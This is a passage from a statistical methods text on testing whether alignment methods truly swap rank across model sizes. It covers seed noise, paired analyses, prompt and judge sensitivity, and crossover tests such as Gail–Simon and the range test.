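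Many papers report an error bar calculated from the number of test questions, which accounts for the random choice of questions but not for training noise. For a model that answers 75% of questions correctly, the standard error from the questions is about 1.4 points with 1,000 questions and 0.14 with 100,000. If σ is 1.5 points and the true gap is 1 point, seed variation alone gives a 43% chance of a false reversal, even with 100,000 questions.

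Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from their 1,000 questions at ±3.4 points and estimate that the variation from training was roughly twice as large. Mao and colleagues also distinguish these two sources of variation in their statistical analysis, which does not treat 200 test questions as 200 independent training runs.

Some researchers instead use the spread among checkpoints saved late in a single run. This requires no extra training, but Verma lists it among the quantities that can't support a claim about seeds. All checkpoints of a run share the same initialization and data order, so their spread can miss differences that another seed would produce. The spread can also be too large, because the model may still be changing. Of 96 coin-toss runs that Mao and colleagues started from later checkpoints, 35 reached 50% accuracy at some scheduled evaluation, but only 15 finished at that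 level. Checkpoint spread is at best a stand-in for σ, and researchers should check it against a few repeated runs.

A few repeated runs, however, give only a rough estimate of σ. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ is the measured standard deviation multiplied by the following factors:

| Seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
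| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

For the Greek study's 4.4 points, the interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The number of seeds needed depends on σ², so detecting a 3.2-point effect could take anywhere from about 11 to about 1,600 seeds. The estimate of 40 is the best available from three runs, but a weak basis for planning an experiment.

Small samples can also look misleadingly precise. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with eight reinforcement learning methods on eight tasks, using 20 seeds each. These are not language models, but few language-model studies can run that many seeds. The 95% confidence interval averaged ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores.

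Pooling seeds from several configurations partly reduces the uncertainty in σ. If six configurations have similar noise, three seeds for each give a pooled estimate with an interval from about 0.72 to 1.65 times the measured value. Pooling within a model size seems safer than pooling across sizes, since Zheng and colleagues found more noise at 7B than at 32B.

### Pairing the seeds

Researchers can sometimes reduce noise by giving both methods the same seeds and calculating the gap separately for each one. If a seed produces an easy data order that helps both methods, the benefit cancels out of the gap. When the two methods' scores have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the standard error of the gap becomes

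σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of seeds needed. A correlation of zero leaves that number unchanged, and a negative one makes the gap noisier.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant called VEPO on mathematics, using the same three seeds for both. At 1.5B, the two methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60 points, so gaps between independent runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.76. The gaps between runs paired by seed were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.17. At 7B, the paired gaps were 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with about 0.59 for independent runs. Pairing reduced the variation at both sizes, but three seeds are too few to measure the reduction precisely.

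Whether runs are paired by seed can change which method appears better. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained a 7B model with GRPO and with a variant, Cue-GRPO, and measured the chance of solving a competition problem at least once in 256 attempts. With the same three seeds, Cue-GRPO scored 46.7%, 52.2% and 46.7%, and GRPO scored 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4%. Cue-GRPO was ahead on every seed. But GRPO was ahead in two of the nine possible combinations of runs, because its second run scored higher than Cue-GRPO's first and third.

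Even with paired seeds, the order of the two methods on a single attempt varied. Cue-GRPO led GRPO by 8.6% to 7.6% with the seed used for the main experiment, but GRPO led by 0.1 and 0.5 points with the other two seeds.

The benefit of sharing a seed depends on what the seed controls. For each seed, Singh and colleagues used the same training prompts and evaluation samples across the methods in a study. SFT and DPO typically use different datasets, so the same seed may not produce matching data orders. A software bug can also prevent the seed from taking effect.

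Mao and colleagues apply a sign-flip permutation test to the paired gaps, which doesn't require assuming a normal distribution. If the methods are equally good and the gaps are distributed symmetrically around zero, each gap is as likely to be positive as negative. The researcher therefore adds up the gaps under every possible assignment of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of assignments whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

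With three seeds, there are only eight ways to assign plus and minus signs to the gaps. Cue-GRPO's gaps over 256 attempts were +3.4, +4.4 and +2.3 points. Only the all-plus and all-minus assignments give a total at least as far from zero as the observed +10.1, so p = 2/8 = 0.25. For a single attempt, the gaps were −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points, and all eight assignments give a total at least as far from zero as the observed +0.4, so p = 1.

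More generally, the smallest possible two-sided p-value with n paired seeds is 2/2ⁿ. This is 0.0625 with five seeds and 0.031 with six, so a study needs at least six seeds to reach the 5% level, even if the same method wins every time. A paired t-test can give a much smaller p-value, about 0.002 for VEPO's three gaps at 1.5B, but it assumes that the gaps are normally distributed, and three runs are too few to confirm that.

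## How much do prompts, test questions and judges move a ranking?

The measured order of two methods can change after training has finished, simply because a researcher tests the models differently. In some recent experiments, rewording a prompt or switching to another judge changed which model came first. In others the order stayed the same. The variation has four sources:

- Questions: a benchmark contains a sample of the questions its makers could have included, and that sample may happen to suit one method.
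- Sampled answers: a language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.
- Prompt wording: two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words can produce different scores.
- Judges: for open-ended answers, researchers often have another language model give the score, which depends on the model they choose and the instructions they write for it.

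Suppose both methods answer the same Q questions under the same P prompts, with R sampled answers per question and prompt, and the same J judges score every answer. A hard question or a strict judge that lowers both scores equally cancels out of the gap. What remains is the extent to which a question, prompt or judge favors one method. At one model size,

variance of the gap = 2 × (σ_q²/Q + σ_a²/(Q × P × R) + σ_p²/P + σ_j²/J)

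where σ_q, σ_p and σ_j are the standard deviations of the method-by-question, method-by-prompt and method-by-judge effects, and σ_a is the standard deviation of repeated answers to one question under one prompt. The factor of 2 arises as in the formula for seeds, and training seeds add their own variance on top. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a fuller formula for a single score, with extra terms for combinations such as one judge's treatment of one question.

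Each term shrinks only when its own source of variation is sampled more often. If σ_p is 2 percentage points, a single prompt contributes 2 × √2 = 2.8 points to the standard error of the gap, no matter how many questions the test has. Using ten prompts reduces this contribution to 0.9 points. The table uses σ_p = 2 points with invented values of 20 points for σ_q and 30 for σ_a, and assumes an answer key instead of a judge. The total standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions.

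| Design, one answer per question and prompt | From questions | From sampled answers | From prompts | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, 1 prompt | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.6 points |
| 5,000 questions, 1 prompt | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.9 points |
| 500 questions, 10 prompts | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 points |

The last two designs both require 5,000 answers per method, but spreading them over ten prompts gives a much smaller error.

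An error bar that accounts only for the choice of questions therefore becomes more misleading as a test grows. Messing checked this on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, using three judge models and five versions of the judge prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

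Messing also gives a realistic figure for σ_p. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on command-line tasks, and each agent runs inside a "harness", the software that supplies its system prompt and tools. The model-by-harness standard deviation was 3.5 points, so testing two models in a single harness contributes about 4.9 points to the standard error of their gap. The leaderboard's published intervals separated 4 of 16 neighboring pairs of models, but intervals that accounted for harnesses and questions separated none.

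### Comparing methods on the same questions

When methods A and B answer the same Q questions, a paired analysis can detect much smaller gaps between their scores than an unpaired one, without extra data. The researcher subtracts B's score from A's on each question, which gives +1, 0 or −1 if answers are marked right or wrong. The average of these differences is the gap, and their standard deviation divided by √Q is its standard error.

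Suppose methods A and B answer the same 500 questions. Both are right on 250, only A on 60, only B on 40, and neither on 150, so A scores 62% and B scores 58%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.1 points, so the 4-point gap is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The paired standard error is 2.0 points, so the same gap is 2.0 standard errors from zero. As with paired seeds, pairing reduces the standard error because the scores are correlated. Here, they are correlated because both methods tend to succeed on the same questions.

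Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of the paired differences into two parts. Data noise is the variation across questions in the expected difference between the models, and only adding questions reduces it. Prediction noise comes from sampling different answers to the same question, and averaging K answers per question divides its variance by K. Wang illustrates the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for typical pairs of models with accuracy near 50%.

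| Analysis | Smallest gap significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that accuracy largely determines the paired standard error when each model gives one answer per question. The standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/Q), where p is the accuracy and Q is the number of questions, or about 2.2 points for 500 questions at 50% accuracy. Readers can use this rule to judge a published gap without the question-level data.

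Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise at common sampling temperatures, which control how random the answers are. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from prediction noise was typically more than twice that from data noise. Averaging several answers is therefore often worthwhile. In a comparison of two training runs on 500 software-repair tasks, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Another seed could still have changed the difference between those two runs.

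The spread across repeated runs of the same test measures only prediction noise, because the questions never change. Researchers estimate data noise from the variation between question averages, but with only a few answers per question, that variation still includes prediction noise, which they have to subtract. With five answers per question on MATH500, skipping this correction gave errors of around 70% in the estimated variance, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

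Averaging also changes what the comparison measures. Wang compares a model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest with one that has a 10% chance of being right on any question. The first model has a much higher average, but the second can solve every question given enough attempts and a reliable checker to pick out its correct answers. This matters for alignment methods because post-training can make a model's answers less diverse.

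These formulas treat questions as independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) provides standard errors for questions that come in related groups. Paraphrases of the same question are also related, so ten paraphrases of 100 questions can't be counted as 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

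### How far does prompt wording change the order?

In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues made small changes to benchmark prompts, such as typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and paraphrases, that left the correct answer unchanged. A single change altered the ranking of six open models, from 4B to 70B parameters, in 63% of cases. In tests without worked examples, adding quotation marks or newlines gave rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 with the original ranking, while splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91.

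The 63% figure includes any change in the order, even a swap between two nearly equal models. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once, so some of the changes may be due to prediction noise.

Part of the apparent effect of prompts comes from the scoring method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 12 prompt templates. When four open models were scored on science questions by the probabilities they assigned to the answer options, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates was 0.30. When a language model judged their written answers against the correct ones, the correlation was 0.92. The same change raised the correlation on GPQA only from 0.15 to 0.50, so better scoring did not always make the ranking stable. On a mathematics benchmark, a carefully written answer checker gave rankings as stable as the judge's, with a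 correlation of 0.96 for both.

Small tests are a poor way to find the best prompt for each method, so choosing prompts this way may be no fairer than giving every method the same prompt. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts for each of three small open models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU. They repeated each ranking with five random draws of 50, 100 or 200 questions. The models always gave their most likely answer, so the rankings varied mainly because of the choice of questions.

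With 50 questions, the average tau between draws ranged from 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the model and benchmark. With 200, it ranged from 0.46 to 0.77, but the five draws still produced at least three different winning prompts in every case. For one model on MMLU, all five draws had different winners.

Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest average score after subtracting one standard error. On held-out draws, this raised one model's GSM8K accuracy from 22.8% to 31.2% with 50 questions, but lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4% with 100. Averaging over a set of prompts fixed in advance seems safer for comparing alignment methods, because it avoids rewarding whichever method had the luckier prompt search.

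### How far do judges change the order?

Hua and colleagues found that a language-model judge can make scores less sensitive to the prompt. But the judge also introduces its own variation, and *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers need to measure it.

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models answered the 80 questions of the conversation benchmark MT-Bench and then scored every model's answers, including their own. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Differences between judges accounted for over 94% of the variance of a model's score when a single judge scored one answer per question. This figure overstates the problem for a ranking, because a judge's general strictness cancels out when the same judge scores every model.

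The gap between two of the models shows what doesn't cancel. GPT-5.2's score minus Claude Sonnet 4.6's, on a scale of 1 to 10, was:

| Judge | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | −0.05 | −0.25 | +0.76 | +0.09 | −0.03 |

The average gap is +0.10, and the standard deviation across judges is 0.39. Some of that spread is noise from the questions and answers, but the sign of the gap depends on the judge. GPT-5.2 has its largest lead when it judges itself.

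Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges, so that each scores an equal share of the answers. With five judgments per question, a single randomly chosen judge picked a different winner than the full panel did in 51% of simulated repetitions. Rotation reduced this to 20% with the same number of judgments. On a mental-health benchmark with more specific scoring criteria, a single judge picked a different winner in 20% of repetitions, and rotation reduced this to zero.

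The wording of the judge's instructions can matter even when the judge stays the same. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues tested 33 combinations of dataset and judging task with five judge models and five prompts, for a total of 825 conditions. The prompts were an original and four paraphrases, and human reviewers checked that the paraphrases kept the original's meaning. In a separate ranking test, one judge model scored the answers of four models under all five prompts, with 100 examples per task.

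| Task | Average tau between prompts | Changed rank positions |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue quality (DailyDialog) | 1.00 | 0% |
| Dialogue quality (Topical-Chat) | 0.83 | 10% |
| Dialogue quality (persona-based) | 0.80 | 10% |
| Summary quality (SummEval) | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness of answers (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 43.3% |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.18 means two prompts put about 41% of model pairs in opposite orders. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third on this task, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last.

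The ranking on SQuAD v2 was unstable even though judges were more consistent about individual answers when judging correctness than when judging open-ended quality. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.47 across prompts for correctness and 0.28 for open-ended quality. The ranking was probably unstable because the four models were nearly equal on SQuAD v2 and further apart on the dialogue task. These results show that judge prompts can reorder models, but four models and 100 examples are weak evidence about how often this happens.

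The effect of changing the judge also differed between two comparisons of actual alignment methods. In *PolyAlign* (2026), which aims to reproduce the range of answers people give, a Llama judge rated HDPO close to supervised fine-tuning, while a Qwen judge rated it substantially lower on usefulness and on similarity to human answers. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares GRPO with a personalized variant under two judges and three judge prompts, and the variant won every time. Its win rate ranged from 67.3% to 75.0% on one dataset and from 50.1%, almost a tie, to 56.0% on the other.

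### Using the same prompts at every model size

If two model sizes are tested on the same prompts, any prompt effect that is equal at both sizes cancels out of the change in the gap between methods A and B, but it still distorts the gap at each size. If A truly leads by 1 point at both sizes and the prompts favor B by 3 points, B appears to lead by 2 points at both. The researcher then correctly finds no reversal but chooses the wrong method.

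Giving every model the same prompts does not remove a method-by-prompt-by-size effect. For example, suppose a prompt asks for a single letter, and a small DPO model ignores this instruction more often than a small SFT model, while large models of both kinds follow it. The prompt then puts DPO at a disadvantage only at the small size, so DPO can seem to overtake SFT as the models grow.

Suppose σ_p is 2 points at each size, and a quarter of the variance σ_p² comes from effects specific to that size. The change in the gap involves four scores. With one prompt at the small size and an unrelated one at the target size, prompts contribute √(4 × 4) = 4 points to the standard error of the change. With the same prompt at both sizes, only the size-specific part remains, and the contribution is √(4 × 1) = 2 points. Averaging over ten shared prompts reduces it to 0.6 points.

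Prompt effects can vary considerably with model size. Romanou and colleagues report the largest accuracy loss that padding, such as quotation marks and newlines, caused in each model, averaged over six benchmarks. It was 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 10.5 for the 70B version. For Qwen models it was 7.2 points at 4B, 16.5 at 8B and 5.4 at 32B, so sensitivity did not simply decline with size. These figures don't compare alignment methods, but they give little reason to assume that a method-by-prompt effect stays constant across sizes.

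### When are prompts a sample from a population?

The standard error should include the method-by-prompt term if the conclusion is meant to hold for prompts outside the study. For example, a researcher who claims that DPO beats SFT for users who phrase requests in their own ways is treating the tested prompts as a sample from a population. A developer who will always use the same prompt can leave the term out.

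*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

If a study treats its prompts as a sample, they should resemble the prompts its conclusion is meant to cover. In Romanou and colleagues' study, paraphrases written by a language model lowered the open models' scores by at most 1.2 points on average, whereas typos and other word-level changes lowered them by 7 to 9 points. A study that samples only polished paraphrases could greatly underestimate the variation that real users' prompts would cause.

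The prompts also need to set the same task. Using four prompts on MMLU, Messing found that wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off responses. Counting those as wrong would have raised wording's share to 70%, so Messing excluded that prompt.

Messing treats prompts as a sample but judges as a fixed set, since researchers usually choose judges deliberately. An average over a fixed set of judges applies only to those judges, and reporting the gap under each one shows how much it depends on the choice of judge. Extending the conclusion to other judges requires including the σ_j²/J term in the variance. With five judges, the average gap of 0.10 between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have a standard error of about 0.17, too large to say which model a new judge would tend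 to prefer.

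## How do you test whether two methods really change places?

To establish a rank reversal, a study has to show that method A is truly ahead at one model size and method B is truly ahead at another. Most available tests come from medicine, where researchers ask whether a treatment helps some patients and harms others, and from plant breeding, where one variety may beat another only in some locations. Statisticians in both fields call this kind of reversal a crossover interaction or a qualitative interaction.

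### Two common tests that don't show a reversal

The ordinary interaction test asks whether the gap is the same at both sizes. If the measured gaps are D₁ and D₂, with standard errors s₁ and s₂ and independent errors, the test statistic is

z = (D₂ − D₁) / √(s₁² + s₂²)

and a value beyond ±1.96 rejects equal gaps at the 5% level. Koti, in *Model-Free Tests for Hypotheses of No Quantitative and No Qualitative Interactions*, gives this test for two groups of patients and sets a separate crossover test beside it. The two are needed because they answer different questions. Suppose A leads by 8 points at the small size and by 3 at the target size, with a standard error of 1 point each time. Then z = −5/1.41 = −3.5, which is overwhelming evidence of an interaction, yet A is clearly ahead at both sizes. A shrinking gap can also disappear when the scores are rescaled.

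The same thing can happen when the measured effects have opposite signs. *Detecting Qualitative Interaction* (Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles) analyzes a trial of mild cooling during brain surgery. Among men, 69% of cooled patients had a good outcome, compared with 57% of uncooled patients. Among women, the figures were 64% and 66%. The interaction test gave p = 0.03, but the crossover tests gave p > 0.2. The benefit probably differed between men and women, but a 2-point deficit among women is weak evidence that cooling harmed them.

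If A beats B significantly at the small size but not at the target size, that doesn't show that A's advantage has gone, though this is another common argument. Suppose the measured gaps are 2.2 and 1.8 points, each with a standard error of 1. Only the first is significant in a two-sided test, but the difference between them is just 0.4 points, with a standard error of 1.4. Even if the true gap is two standard errors at both sizes, each test has only about a 52% chance of detecting it, so about half of such studies will find significance at exactly one size. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against the same inference in cancer research, because a comparison within one group of patients usually has little power.

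Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, explain that a better test of "an effect here, none there" is hard to build because it would need evidence that one gap is exactly zero, and no finite amount of data can distinguish zero from a very small number. The standard likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the data fit with and without the hypothesis, can never reject in this case. They suggest testing instead whether the larger gap is at least some chosen multiple of the smaller one, ignoring signs. This test can show that a lead has mostly disappeared, but not that it has passed to the other method.

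### The two-size test

For two model sizes, the right test is simple. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, recommend concluding that the signs differ only if

- the measured gaps have opposite signs, and
- each gap is more than 1.64 standard errors from zero.

The cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level is 1.64. The p-value of the whole test is the larger of the two one-sided p-values, so the result is significant only if both one-sided tests are. Miller and colleagues derived this test and then found that Russek-Cohen and Simon had already published it in 1993.

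Using two tests doesn't require a cutoff stricter than 1.64 standard errors, though some economists have used 1.96 because they thought it did. A false alarm requires both tests to succeed, so adding the second test makes one less likely. In the worst case, A leads by a wide margin at one size and the methods tie exactly at the other. There is then a 5% chance of a false alarm, because noise must put B at least 1.64 standard errors ahead at the tied size.

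In the first section's invented example, A went from 4 points ahead to 3 points behind. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points and three seeds per method at each size, the standard error of each gap is 1.22 points. The gaps are 3.3 and 2.4 standard errors from zero, so the study has shown a reversal, with p = 0.007. With one seed per method, the second gap is 1.4 standard errors from zero, below the cutoff of 1.64, so the same scores would not show a reversal. If the researcher estimates the standard deviation from the runs, the cutoff comes from Student's t distribution and is higher. With three seeds per method and a separate estimate at each size, it is 2.13.

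The cutoff of 1.64 also holds if the errors at the two sizes are positively correlated, as they tend to be when both sizes are tested on the same questions. Miller and colleagues verified numerically that it holds for negative correlations down to about −0.75. A popular shortcut is to resample the data many times and declare a reversal if the two gaps have the same sign in fewer than 5% of the resamples. This is valid when the errors are independent, but when they are correlated, the false-alarm rate can be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

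The test rarely declares a reversal when both true gaps are close to zero. If the methods tie at both sizes, it falsely declares one only 0.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the true gaps are half a standard error in opposite directions, it detects the reversal only 1.6% of the time. Miller and colleagues constructed a test without this weakness, but they advise against using it because it would declare a reversal for some pairs of observed gaps only 0.05 standard errors from zero. When they exclude such tests, the simple test is the most powerful for most correlations.

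### Tests for three or more sizes

With more sizes, noise is more likely to change the sign of at least one gap, so the cutoff has to rise. Gail and Simon published the most widely used test in 1985. It divides each gap by its standard error, squares the result, and adds up the squares separately for the positive and negative gaps. The test rejects the hypothesis that one method is at least as good as the other at every size if the smaller sum exceeds a critical value.

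The critical value again comes from the worst case, in which A leads by a wide margin at one of k sizes and the methods tie at the other k − 1. Each tied size shows B ahead half the time, like a coin toss. If h of them do, B's sum follows a chi-square distribution with h degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of h squared standard normal variables. For a smaller sum of Q, the p-value is therefore

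p = Σ (from h = 1 to k − 1) of C(k − 1, h)/2^(k−1) × P(χ²_h > Q)

where C(k − 1, h) is the number of ways to choose h sizes out of k − 1. The documentation for the statistics package SAS, in SAS's *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions*, describes the same combination of binomial and chi-square probabilities. Held (2024), in *Test for qualitative interaction by Gail and Simon*, provides a function in the programming language R that needs only the gaps and their standard errors.

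*A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions* (Piantadosi and Gail, 1993) introduced the main alternative, the range test. This test uses only the largest and smallest standardized gaps, and it finds a reversal if the largest is above a cutoff and the smallest is below minus that cutoff. The same worst case determines the cutoff.

| Model sizes | Gail–Simon: smaller sum must exceed | Range test: both extremes must exceed |
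|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.71 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 4.23 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 6.50 | 2.23 |

For two sizes the tests are identical, since 1.645² = 2.71. For three or more they can disagree. Suppose the gaps at three sizes, from smallest to largest, are −3, −1 and +2 points, each with a standard error of 1. The squared negative gaps sum to 9 + 1 = 10, and the squared positive gap is 4. The smaller of these, 4, is below 4.23, so the Gail–Simon test does not reject (p = 0.057). The range test does reject, because the largest gaps in each direction, 3 and 2, are both above 1.95 (p = 0.045). With gaps of −1.5, −1.5 and +3, the Gail–Simon test rejects because the smaller sum is 4.5, but the range test does not, because neither negative gap is larger than 1.95 in size.

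Piantadosi and Gail found that the range test has more power when the direction changes in only a few groups, and the Gail–Simon test has more power when it changes in several. A researcher who expects B to overtake A only at the largest size should therefore prefer the range test. The researcher has to choose before seeing the data, because running both tests and reporting whichever one rejects raises the false-alarm rate.

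If the decision concerns only two sizes, it is better to name them in advance and use the two-size test. In the example with gaps of −3, −1 and +2, a researcher who had committed to comparing the smallest and largest models would get p = 0.023. The middle size adds nothing to that comparison, and including it raises the cutoff. The tests for three or more sizes also assume that errors are independent across sizes, so their critical values are only approximate when all sizes are tested on the same questions.

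Newer tests recover some of the lost power. Gail and Simon's test gives p = 0.088 for a trial in their paper with four groups of patients. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) applies a 2019 test to the same data and obtains p = 0.040. It also provides a procedure for identifying, after a rejection, which groups have a positive effect and which have a negative one, while keeping the overall error rate at 5%. For alignment methods, such a procedure could show at which sizes each method leads. Tests of this kind, which discard p-values above a threshold and rescale the rest, usually detected crossovers more often than the Gail–Simon test did in simulations reported in *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017).

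### How many seeds does it take to detect a crossover?

In the most favorable case, establishing a crossover takes roughly twice as many seeds as establishing an interaction, and in other cases it takes far more. Suppose the run-to-run standard deviation σ is 1.5 points and the true gap between the methods goes from +1 to −1.

The interaction test is meant to detect a change of 2 points. With n seeds per method and size, the variance of the change is 4σ²/n, so its standard error is 3/√n. For 80% power, the change must equal 2.8 standard errors, as in the earlier formula for seeds. This gives n = (2.8 × 3/2)² = 17.6, which rounds up to 18 seeds.

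The two-size test has to succeed at both sizes. For an 80% chance of two successes, each test needs a power of √0.8, or 89%. The true gap at each size must then be 1.645 + 1.25 = 2.9 standard errors, and

n = 2σ² × 2.9² / 1² = 37.7

or 38 seeds. With only 18 seeds, the chance of establishing the crossover is 41%.

This comparison assumes equal gaps in the two directions. If they are unequal, the smaller one determines most of the cost.

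| True gaps, small and target size | Seeds to detect an interaction | Seeds to detect a crossover |
|---|---|---|
| +4 and −3 | 2 | 4 |
| +1 and −1 | 18 | 38 |
| +1 and −0.5 | 32 | 112 |
| +1 and −0.1 | 59 | about 2,800 |

Each figure is for one method at one model size and assumes 80% power and a known σ. The last row matters little in practice because a deficit of 0.1 points rarely affects a decision.

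Extra seeds at the small size help only up to a point. With gaps of +1 and −1 and 100 seeds per method at the small size, the study still needs 28 per method at the target size. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, prove that the power of the Gail–Simon test can't exceed that of the best test that uses only the groups where the effect has the less common direction. In one of their examples, a trial has ten equally large centers and 80% power to detect the average effect. If two centers have an effect of the same size as the average but in the opposite direction, the chance of detecting the crossover is at most 35%. Likewise, if B leads A by 1 point only at the target size, and the study has three seeds per method there, the chance of establishing the reversal is at most 20%, however many small models the researcher trains.

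Boos and colleagues also simulated five groups in which the direction of the effect truly differed. The interaction test rejected 77% of the time, the range test 8% and the Gail–Simon test 4%. They worry that researchers typically find a significant interaction, then run a crossover test, get a nonsignificant result and conclude that the variation is harmless. With so little power, the crossover test was nearly certain to be nonsignificant even if the direction of the effect differed.

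### Comparing several methods at once

Five methods form ten pairs, so a researcher who tests them all for a reversal has ten chances of a false alarm. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level equally among the pairs. Each one-sided test must then be significant at the 0.5% level, which raises the cutoff from 1.64 to 2.58 standard errors.

In the earlier example with five methods, A led B by 2 points at the small size, and B led A by 4 at the target size. Suppose σ is 1.5 points and there are five seeds per method at each size, so every gap has a standard error of 0.95 points. The gaps between A and B are then 2.1 and 4.2 standard errors from zero. A researcher who chose this pair in advance can report a reversal, but one who found it by searching all ten pairs can't.

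Another approach is to work out which ranks each method could have. The economists Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed confidence sets for this purpose. A simple version tests every pair of methods at each size, correcting for the number of comparisons. A method's best possible rank is one more than the number of methods significantly above it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of methods minus the number significantly below it. The example has 20 comparisons, so a gap must exceed 3.02 standard errors, or 2.9 points, to be significant.

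| Method | Possible ranks, small size | Possible ranks, target size |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 2–3 |
| B | 1–2 | 1 |
| C | 3–4 | 2–3 |
| D | 3–4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

Each method's two sets overlap, so the data don't establish that any rank changed. But B is the only candidate for first place at the target size. That is enough to choose B, even though the study doesn't show whether it was already the best at the small size.

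Plant breeders face a much larger version of this problem. *Selecting genotypes by clustering, for qualitative genotype by environment interaction* (Moro and Denis, 1997) analyzes the yields of 41 cultivars (cultivated varieties) at seven locations. With 820 pairs of cultivars and 21 pairs of locations, there are 17,220 possible reversals.

Moro and Denis sort the cultivars into groups, each with a "leader" that the other members rarely outperform, and test only for reversals between a leader and the members of its group. They use a test that Azzalini and Cox proposed in 1984, and declare a reversal if the gaps between two cultivars at two locations have opposite signs and both exceed a cutoff in size. They choose the cutoff so that the false-alarm rate is α when the two cultivars are truly equal at both locations. Two opposite results, each with a one-sided probability of α₁, then have a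 joint probability of 2α₁², so α₁ = √(α/2).

For α = 5%, this gives α₁ = 16% and a cutoff of about 1.0 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for the two-size test. The cutoffs differ because they assume different worst cases. If A leads by a wide margin at one size and ties with B at the other, the lower cutoff produces a false alarm 16% of the time. One alignment method may well be far ahead at small sizes, so 1.64 is the safer choice. Moro and Denis also mention a stricter option that Baker described in 1988, a Gail–Simon test with the significance level adjusted for the number of comparisons.

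The grouping can also be used to draw up a shortlist instead of picking a single winner. Moro and Denis split the groups until no member has a significant reversal with its leader. On the 41 cultivars, this produced six groups and four cultivars on their own, which leaves ten candidates for further study. The stricter Gail–Simon test left only seven candidates, but five cultivars were still involved in reversals that were significant in the individual tests. Moro and Denis caution that a leader is not proven superior at every location, so breeders should take care before discarding the rest. A developer with many alignment methods could likewise use small models to shortlist methods for the target size.

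### Reversed, stable or undetermined

A study with too few seeds can miss a real reversal, so failing to find one does not show that the order is stable. To show stability, the researcher first sets a margin, the smallest gap that would matter to the decision, before seeing the data. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out a deficit larger than that margin.

Suppose the researcher names method A in advance as the one expected to stay ahead. Three verdicts are possible:

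- Stable within the margin: at every size, the measured gap minus 1.64 standard errors is above minus the margin. A may be slightly behind somewhere, but not by enough to matter.
- Reversed: the order is not stable within the margin, and the two-size test (or, for more sizes, the crossover test chosen in advance) rejects.
- Undetermined: neither condition holds.

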